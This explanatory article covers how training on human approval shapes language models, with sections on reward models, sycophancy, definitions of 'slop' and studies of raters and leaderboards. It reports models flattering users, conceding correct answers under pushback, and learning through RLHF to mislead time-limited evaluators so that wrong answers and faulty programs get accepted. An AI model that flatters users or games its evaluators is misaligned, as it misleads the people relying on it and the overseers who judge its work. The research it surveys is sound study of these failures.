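# Engagement-Optimised AI Content and Its Effects on Accuracy and Quality

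## How language models are trained on human approval

Engagement-optimised AI content is text, images or video from AI systems that companies have trained, selected or promoted according to what people like. Companies infer this from engagement signals, such as a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers, a return visit, a click or time spent watching. These signals are easy to collect and give some indication of quality, because people tend to dislike useless or rude answers. They are much less informative about accuracy, since the person judging an answer often asked the question because they did not know the answer. A system can therefore become better at getting approval without becoming more accurate, and may even become less accurate.

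Chatbots are the clearest case, because human approval enters their training directly. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. To turn this model into an assistant, developers train it further, a step they call post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), shows the difference this makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A Llama model from Meta without post-training names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model with post-training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

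### From imitation to reward

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or existing models, and train the model to imitate them. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of adding more text like it. But each example contains only one acceptable answer and doesn't show what makes one answer better than another.

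OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals give each response a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the choice of signals and weights shapes how the finished model behaves.

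No company can ask a person to score every response in training, so developers build a substitute. They gather preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person chose, and train a second model on them to predict such choices. This second model is the reward model. The usual formula for it goes back to work by the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

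P is the predicted probability that a person picks answer A over answer B, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It corrects the model most where its predictions were furthest off.

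The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change the result, so no particular score means that an answer is true. The data are also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

With a reward model in place, the language model's own training usually pursues this objective:

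maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r(x, y) is the answer's score, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. π is the set of probabilities that the model in training assigns to possible answers, and π₀ is the same set for the model as it was when this stage began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets differ. It is zero when they are identical and grows large when the new model assigns high probability to answers that the old one would almost never have given. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this difference, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to raise the score.

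Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what they want. During long training, the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment that split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. A language model trained against the first reward model kept scoring higher on it, but after about 150,000 training samples its scores on the second stopped improving. The penalty slows over-optimisation by keeping the language model close to its earlier version, but it does not measure accuracy. If a small shift towards flattery raises the reward, the penalty for that shift is also small.

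### What each signal measures

Paid raters give developers the most control. They compare two answers and mark which is better, often on a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Developers can ask them to judge accuracy, which a rater with enough time and expertise can check, or some other quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. That is a reasonable criterion for a fictional companion, but the company learns very little about factual accuracy from these rankings.

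Public voting also relies on comparisons, but the voters are unpaid and do not get detailed instructions. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the result. But a vote does not include a reason, so a vote from someone who checked the answer counts the same as one from someone who liked its tone.

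Thumbs and emoji reactions come from people using a product for their own purposes. OpenAI finds the thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. Positive reactions are harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's general chatbot can put on a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and help with personal writing. Users often left one to say thank you or goodbye, but training on hearts counts these as ratings of the reply. A reward model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and language models trained too heavily to maximise its scores began to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

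Return visits are better evidence that people find a product worth having. Han and colleagues looked at which new users were still active in their second week. Users whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and a return visit is hard to trace to any single answer. Nie and colleagues tried a quicker measure, whether the user writes again within ten minutes. They treat this as a sign of satisfaction, but a user may also write again to complain that the first answer was wrong. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept raters' preferences as the main reward and used only two user signals, continuing and thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

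Clicks and watch time matter most in social media feeds. People click before they have read or watched anything, so clicks measure how appealing a headline or thumbnail is. Watch time shows that the content held someone's attention, which a false story can do as well as a true one.

User signals can also affect which model the public gets without being used in training. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users. It gives the new model to a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta ran seven-day A/B tests on its chat characters. According to Nie and colleagues, seven of eight new models raised engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. If a company prefers the version that wins such a test, it is selecting for approval,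 even if every reward signal in training measured something else.

### Sycophancy, fabrication and bad style

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Lambert gives two example replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One is curt and the other sympathetic, but both advise practice and rest. The sympathetic reply is not sycophantic, because its advice is just as sound.

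Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the rule in OpenAI's published guidelines that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. For factual questions, a tester can check this fairly cleanly by asking the same thing twice, once neutrally and once with the user's own opinion attached, and seeing whether the facts change. Requests for advice or criticism are harder to test because they may have no single right answer. Under the same guidelines, the model should respond to such requests with constructive feedback rather than just praise.

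Fabrication, also called hallucination, is a false statement, quotation or source that a model presents as real. It can happen even when there is no user to please. A model that has learned to predict text can produce a correctly formatted court citation, whether or not the case exists, because it has learned the format from its training text. Training for approval can make fabrication worse if raters do not check references and prefer a confident one to an admission of ignorance. But a made-up citation alone is not evidence that training for approval caused it. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without the approval signal, or a similar test.

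Training on preferences can also produce needless length, heavy formatting and stock openings such as "Certainly!", which irritate readers. These faults of style are a separate problem from fabrications and sycophantic endorsements, because an editor could remove them without changing any fact or recommendation in the answer.

### When approval outweighs correctness

An invented example shows how the weights decide between two answers. A tenant is sure that a lease allows them to leave early and asks a chatbot to confirm it. The lease does not allow it. One candidate answer bluntly tells the tenant so, and it scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for approval. The other agrees with the tenant, and it scores 0 for correctness and 0.9 for approval. Let w be the weight on approval and 1 − w the weight on correctness, so that the two weights sum to 1:

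- Blunt and correct: (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.4 = 1 − 0.6w
- Agreeable and wrong: (1 − w) × 0 + w × 0.9 = 0.9w

The two answers score the same when w, the weight on approval, is two thirds. With equal weights, the correct answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.45. When the weight on approval is 0.7, the wrong answer scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.58, and training pushes the model towards it even though nobody has decided to reward falsehood.

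Real systems use more signals and combine them less simply, but Meta has published the weights for one case. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so the weights controlled how strongly training pushed towards each goal, rather than adding up marks for a single answer as in the lease example. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the second version earned 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third earned 28% more. The average helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in the second and third versions. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone.

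The helpfulness score in that study comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so its fall does not directly measure a loss of accuracy. It does show that optimising harder for one signal can worsen results on the others, even when their nominal weights stay the same. OpenAI gave a related explanation for the flattery that led it to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. It said that several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened its main reward signal.

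### Where no automatic check exists

The lease example assumes that something can score correctness reliably, which is often possible in mathematics and programming. In one of Lambert's examples, a model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the program runs the model's solution on inputs with known outputs. Neither check uses a reward model or anyone's opinion, so flattery cannot affect the score. The mathematics check is narrow, however, because it covers only the final number and not the model's explanation.

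Most advice and prose can't be checked this way. Even an explanation of a basic idea in economics has to be judged for clarity, completeness and accuracy by a person or by a model trained on people's judgements. Suppose the judge in the lease example is partly fooled and gives the wrong answer 0.5 for correctness instead of 0. The wrong answer now wins when approval has more than half the weight, whereas before it needed more than two thirds. If the judge can't tell the two answers apart and gives them the same correctness score, the agreeable one wins at any weight on approval above zero, so a company could put almost all the weight on correctness and still train the model towards the wrong answer.

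Developers have tried to narrow this gap with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt and used by a language model to grade answers. Lambert reports meaningful gains from them in scientific reasoning and factuality, though their effect depends heavily on the criteria. He reprints one rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include giving exactly five artefacts, which is easy to check, and conveying intrigue and mystery. The rubric lists accuracy separately as a principle, not a hard rule, and the grading model would need correct information about each artefact's history to apply it.

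The same division appears in what AI systems can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Their claim is about measured performance, and the lack of a reliable reward for open-ended work is only one possible reason for the gap.

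## What counts as low-quality AI-generated text

Where no automatic check exists, a company must decide what makes writing bad before it can reward good writing or filter out bad writing. The popular word for bad AI content is "slop", which Merriam-Webster named its word of the year for 2025, but people use it for different things. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics reports in *"AI Slop" and the Information Ecosystem* that participants at a March 2026 workshop agreed that slop is hard to define precisely.

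Suppose the chatbot in the previous section's lease example replies in three clear, well-organised paragraphs, concluding that the tenant may leave early. The tenant asked for this answer and is pleased with it, but it is wrong.

### Definitions of slop

Merriam-Webster, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that people usually produce in quantity with AI. The word "usually" allows for a single text, such as the lease answer. That answer is slop if "quality" includes accuracy, but not if it means only polish, and Merriam-Webster does not specify which.

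Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, compares slop to spam. Willison, a programmer who uses language models heavily, objects to AI text that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". One example is a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the city's attractions. The lease answer is not slop by this definition, because the tenant asked for it. It would become slop if the tenant pasted it unread into an email to the landlord, and so would a correct answer. The definition is a sensible rule about what to send to other people, but it doesn't help the person who asked the question judge the reply.

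Willison (2026) later quoted another definition of slop, from a Bluesky user called Neurotica whose coworker had been sending raw output from Google's Gemini. It defines slop as anything that takes people more effort to consume than it took to produce. Furze (2026), in *What is AI slop?*, prefers this to the dictionary's version. Whether the lease answer meets this definition depends on whether checking it counts as consuming it. A tenant who rereads the lease and phones an adviser may spend hours on the answer, while one who simply believes it spends a minute, about as long as it took to type the question. An answer with a convincing mistake is therefore less likely to count as slop, because tenants are less likely to check it.

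Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, collected 516 Reddit posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025 that contained the phrase "AI slop", and sorted them by theme. Defects in the content came up in 305 of them, and 110 concerned the platforms that kept showing it. Visual faults, such as merged bodies and distorted faces, were the most common defect, with 108 mentions. Only 39 posts and comments were about false claims, though some of these were serious. One user's parents had given up prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated advertisements. Another 35 objected to the content because a machine had made it. Some users liked the message of one AI image but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Enjoyment was also fairly common, with 68 mentions.

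From this material, Li and Banks define slop as AI-generated content that has built-in defects, that platforms encourage through how they rank content and make money, and that audiences contest. The lease answer has a defect, but no platform spread it and its only reader is happy with it, so it falls outside the definition. Li and Banks designed the definition for images and video, not private conversations. Their counts come from people who already use the phrase "AI slop", mostly in forums about visual platforms, so the counts are better evidence of what those people notice than of which faults are most common.

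In *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, So and Long (2026) describe slop as a condition of society, not a kind of object. They argue that AI content has become so plentiful, and so competent on the surface, that people can no longer rely on the signs they once used to judge quality. Fluent prose and specialist vocabulary used to take some effort or knowledge, which gave readers a reason to trust them. This account can't settle whether the lease answer is slop, but it explains why the tenant believes it, because wrong answers are now as polished as right ones. The framework is theoretical and includes no new data, but So and Long propose ways to test it, such as studying how people use LinkedIn's button for marking posts as AI slop.

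### Careless speech

A term from legal scholarship fits the lease answer better. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, write about "careless speech", meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for truth. For a model's output to qualify, it must respond to a prompt that calls for facts, and an average user must have good reason to take it as true. Even a question about the best way to cook a steak calls for some facts. The output must also have at least one of seven faults:

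- false or invented statements
- reliance on one viewpoint where several are well established
- correct statements without the context a reader needs to interpret them
- no sign of uncertainty where the model has little to go on
- no references for factual claims
- references that the model did not draw from the works it lists
- inaccurate summaries of the sources it cites

Many of the examples given by Wachter and colleagues are small slips. ChatGPT 3.5 stated that companies need explicit consent to process personal data under European law, although consent is only one of several legal grounds. In another case, a chatbot quoted a rule of judicial conduct almost correctly but gave it the wrong number. The author who described the case was unsure how to classify such a mistake. Wachter and colleagues consider such errors a greater risk than obvious fabrications, because they can convince experts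 as well as lay readers. They also expect the damage to build up as people repeat careless answers and developers train new models on them. They illustrate these arguments with single outputs from early chatbots, which do not show how often such errors occur or how much harm they do.

Wachter and colleagues considered calling this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech meant to convince without regard for truth. They decided the term does not quite fit current chatbots, because developers train them partly for accuracy.

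The wrong lease answer is clearly careless speech, but the definition is broad. If the chatbot had correctly told the tenant that the lease does not allow an early exit, but had not cited the clause, that answer would also fit a literal reading of the definition, because it makes a factual claim without a reference. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular output qualifies.

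### What professional editors mark as slop

To find out which faults lead readers to call a text slop, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, first surveyed 19 experts in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy. Only 11 had met the word in connection with AI, but all 19 were asked to define it and list its characteristics. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers grouped the answers into seven codes under three themes:

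| Theme | Code | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words that convey little |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not serve the question or task |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
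| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation that makes the text hard to follow |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or the wrong voice |

Only one of the seven codes covers factual accuracy. The bias code is broader than its name suggests, since the experts complained mainly about missing opinions. A film review that gives only the star rating and budget would have this fault.

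Five professional copy-editors tried out the codes, and three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, took part in the main study. It used 150 news articles and 100 short answers to real Bing searches. The news set mixed human-written articles with AI versions by models such as GPT-4o and Claude, and language models wrote the search answers from web passages. The editors first read each text and decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted each faulty passage and gave it a code. They were warned that a text is not slop just because it reads like AI.

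To measure agreement, Shaib and colleagues gave all three editors the same 45 articles and 10 answers. The editors often highlighted the same passages, with overlap scores between 0.64 and 0.80 for the three pairs, where 1 is complete overlap. These scores somewhat overstate agreement, because the calculation counts any text that neither editor highlighted as complete overlap and does not correct for chance.

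For the overall label, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which does correct for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The editors labelled 36% of the articles as slop on average. If two people each applied the label to a random 36% of texts, they would both label about 13% and both leave about 41% unlabelled, so they would agree on about 54% by chance.

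The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. With 54% agreement expected by chance, this means they agreed on between 48% and 59% of the texts. The pair with the highest overlap on passages, 0.80, had the lowest kappa. These two editors mostly highlighted the same passages but often drew different conclusions about the whole text.

Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look too low when one label is much rarer than the other, so they also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem. AC1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, which is still weak, and from 0.12 to 0.42 for news alone. The editors gave the label before reading the text in detail, so it reflects a first impression.

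### Which faults matter for which text

Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to get the slop label. In Shaib and colleagues' statistical model of the whole collection, all seven codes predicted the label. Relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors, though only by a small margin. Agreement between editors, measured by AC1, was only 0.24 for both relevance and tone, compared with 0.75 for factuality.

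The significant predictors differed by type of text. For news articles, they were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, while factual faults did not reliably predict the label. For search answers, factual and structural faults were the strongest predictors. One likely reason is length, since the search answers averaged 55 words, which leaves little room for padding, while the articles averaged 871. Another may be that the editors spent only 10 to 15 minutes on each article, too little time to verify every claim and quotation. The news result may therefore mean that a false statement in a smooth article is easy to miss, which is what Wachter and colleagues worry about. It does not mean that accuracy is unimportant in journalism.

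The editors also applied different standards. In the news articles, one editor reacted to padding, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. For another, padding was the only significant predictor, and no code reliably predicted the third editor's label. A company that combines such judgements into a single score is averaging different ideas about quality, and the score will change if it hires different editors.

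### Can software do the judging?

Shaib and colleagues gave three language models the same guide as the editors, asked them to label texts as slop or not, and compared their labels with the editors'. Precision is the share of a model's slop labels that the editors had also given, and recall is the share of the editors' slop labels that the model also gave.

| Model | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
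| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The editors labelled about 35% of these texts as slop, while GPT-5 labelled 8%, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%. GPT-5 would flag about four of every 35 texts that the editors had labelled as slop.

The models' low kappas should be interpreted with care, however, because the editors' kappas with one another were only between −0.12 and 0.11. The models agreed with the editors about as well as the editors agreed among themselves, and no model could score well against labels this inconsistent. The difference in leniency is stronger evidence of a problem, because it does not depend on which texts each editor rejected.

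Even when asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5 identified news articles with faults only about as well as random flagging would. It now highlighted something in 80% of the articles, compared with 82% for the editors, and Shaib and colleagues report a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. Because 82% of the articles had a fault, flagging 80% of them at random would score about 0.82 and 0.80. GPT-5 was also poor at locating the faults within articles. It highlighted 374 passages, compared with the editors' 135, but on average its selections covered only 3% of the text that the editors had highlighted.

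Other methods did only slightly better. The best statistical model used features of sentence structure and scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores from a model that Chakrabarty and other researchers had trained to rate writing quality correlated only weakly with the editors' labels, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for search answers. A small Qwen model trained to find faulty passages had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, well above GPT-5's results with the full guide.

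The three models in the labelling test came out between December 2024 and August 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may find more of these faults, but better models would not settle what the label should mean. If a company scored training answers with a judge as lenient as GPT-5 was in this test, most of the texts that editors dislike would pass, and approval could again determine which writing counts as good or bad.

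Tools that detect AI authorship do not solve this problem, because knowing whether AI wrote a text does not establish its quality. They also make mistakes. So and Long cite research in which detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than 60% of texts by non-native English writers. Another study they cite found accuracy below 40%, falling to 22% after light editing. Developers of some detectors have reported much better results, but even a perfect detector would flag both a correct AI answer about the lease and a wrong one.

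Quality control therefore has to start from what the text is for. In an invented example from the editors' guide, someone asks how to improve their marathon time and is told that running is excellent exercise, good for the heart, the mood and weight control. This is true but doesn't help the runner. The lease answer is relevant, concise and easy to follow, but wrong on the one point that matters to the tenant. A check for factual errors would catch the lease answer but miss the problem with the marathon one, while a check for relevance would do the reverse. Some texts don't need to be polished or complete. One expert in the survey pointed out that sloppy notes and student drafts can be a useful step towards something better.

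## What human raters and leaderboard voters reward

Preference data rarely include reasons, so developers must infer whether accuracy, tone, length or something else decided a choice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues made one of the first detailed attempts in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), after finding sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected. When the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

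Those models are long out of date, but their developers trained all five partly on human feedback, as developers still do. Sharma and colleagues therefore then looked for the cause in that feedback.

### How much agreement counts

They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's records of crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the crowd worker's choice from these labels:

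P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight of that feature, which the researchers estimated from the choices. This is the usual preference formula for reward models, but it replaces the difference between two scores with a weighted list of features, which has the advantage that a person can read the weights.

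The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs outside its training data. A far larger reward model trained on the same records reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what was predictable.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though its exact rank depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so raters did not generally choose flattery over truth, but agreeing with the user gave an answer an additional advantage. The estimate relies on GPT-4 to recognise which answer was more truthful, and where GPT-4 missed an error, the analysis could not properly separate the effect of agreement from that of accuracy.

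To compare correction with agreement directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One reply only corrected the user, another also explained the correction, and a third agreed convincingly. The researchers made the agreeing reply hard to beat by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

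The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a reply agreeing with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison sets a persuasive paragraph against a flat contradiction, so the score may reflect the explanation as much as the agreement. When the correction also came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

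Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. The experiment therefore measures whether an outsider can recognise a well-written falsehood, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right. A user who holds the mistaken belief may be easier to win over than these raters.

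### When optimisation reduced sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether optimising against a reward model makes answers more sycophantic, as it might if the reward model sometimes scores agreement above truth. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N rose from 1 to 32, the answers picked by the Claude 2 reward model agreed less often with the user's wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes about who had written a poem.

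During its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to make more mistakes about poets and give more biased feedback on arguments. The same reward model thus had opposite effects on one kind of sycophancy, depending on how the developers used it and which model they used it with. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must have contributed.

Even as sycophancy fell, the reward model still chose sycophantic answers it could have avoided. The researchers made a second version by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This version consistently picked less sycophantic answers than the original. For the hardest misconceptions, they also had the Claude 2 reward model choose from 4,096 replies written by a model prompted to be sycophantic. It chose a sycophantic reply for about 75%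 of these misconceptions, although only about 25% had no truthful reply available.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more sycophantic. In this theory, a specific bias in raters' comparisons determines whether the learned reward favours agreement over correctness. Experiments with several models and datasets supported this, since the measured bias in the reward predicted which way a model's behaviour would shift. Developers can therefore test a reward model for this bias before using it in training.

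### Where reward models depart from people

A reward model can also turn a weak tendency in people's choices into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Correlations alone can't separate these features because they often appear together. A long answer, for example, is more likely to contain a list. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, while changing as little else as possible, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for the effect of the feature.

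They made 100 such pairs for each feature, asked three people to judge each pair and took the majority's choice. Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset scored the same pairs. On average, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50%, which is worse than chance.

The reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15%. For sycophancy, the models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so the two disagreed on roughly 40%. Commercial chatbots acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about half. A company that replaces its raters with such a judge to save money could reward flattery more than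 the raters would have.

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had chosen an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, people slightly disliked the five features overall (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models clearly favoured them (+0.36).

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models to score the chosen answer above this altered one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by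 3.4 points.

For sycophancy, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the correction made them favour such answers even less. The study treats the majority's choice as the right one, which makes sense for lists. But a developer may want a reward model to be stricter about flattery than the public is, in which case the rise is not necessarily a failure.

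### Penalising agreement also penalises correct agreement

When a question has a known answer, testers can judge agreement with the user by whether it is correct instead of whether it is popular. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, using questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a right or wrong suggestion and checked whether the model favoured the answer that matched the suggestion.

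| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. In almost a third of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led a public ranking of reward models, sided with the user against a correct answer it had picked unaided. DeBERTa agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. AllenAI's model almost always agreed when the user was right, but it also agreed more than half the time when the user was wrong.

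Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the habit from inside the models. A reward model converts each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over examples with a trait and over examples without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, which they scaled to length 1. They subtracted whatever part of h lay along that direction:

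h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends along p, and the model calculates the new score from h′.

This worked well for expressions of doubt. Before the change, all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because wrong answers stated flatly then often scored higher than the correct ones. Such scoring directly rewards a chatbot for sounding certain. Removing the direction for doubt shrank the penalty, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

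The same method failed for agreement because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. In these models, the signal for agreeing with the user overlaps with signals that help identify good answers. In the lease example, a reward model corrected this way might give a chatbot a lower score for confirming something the tenant has understood correctly.

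Developers had trained the newer reward models on data selected to remove a preference for long answers. This had a similar side effect, as several of the models penalised length and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, so it is still unclear how much of each bias a chatbot trained on them would pick up.

### More convincing answers from the same knowledge

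Even a reward model that copied its raters perfectly would copy their mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model learns to satisfy raters who have limited time. They used two tasks in which the right answer was known but hard to check quickly. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. Evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own inputs.

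The researchers tested three ways of training. For reading, they used one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63).

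| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column is the clearest measure because it includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, the trained model's errors were harder to spot. In the task-specific reading test, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two options.

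Carelessness does not explain why the evaluators got worse. They were paid more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). The share of evaluators who individually got worse ranged from 71% in one reading test to 90% in programming.

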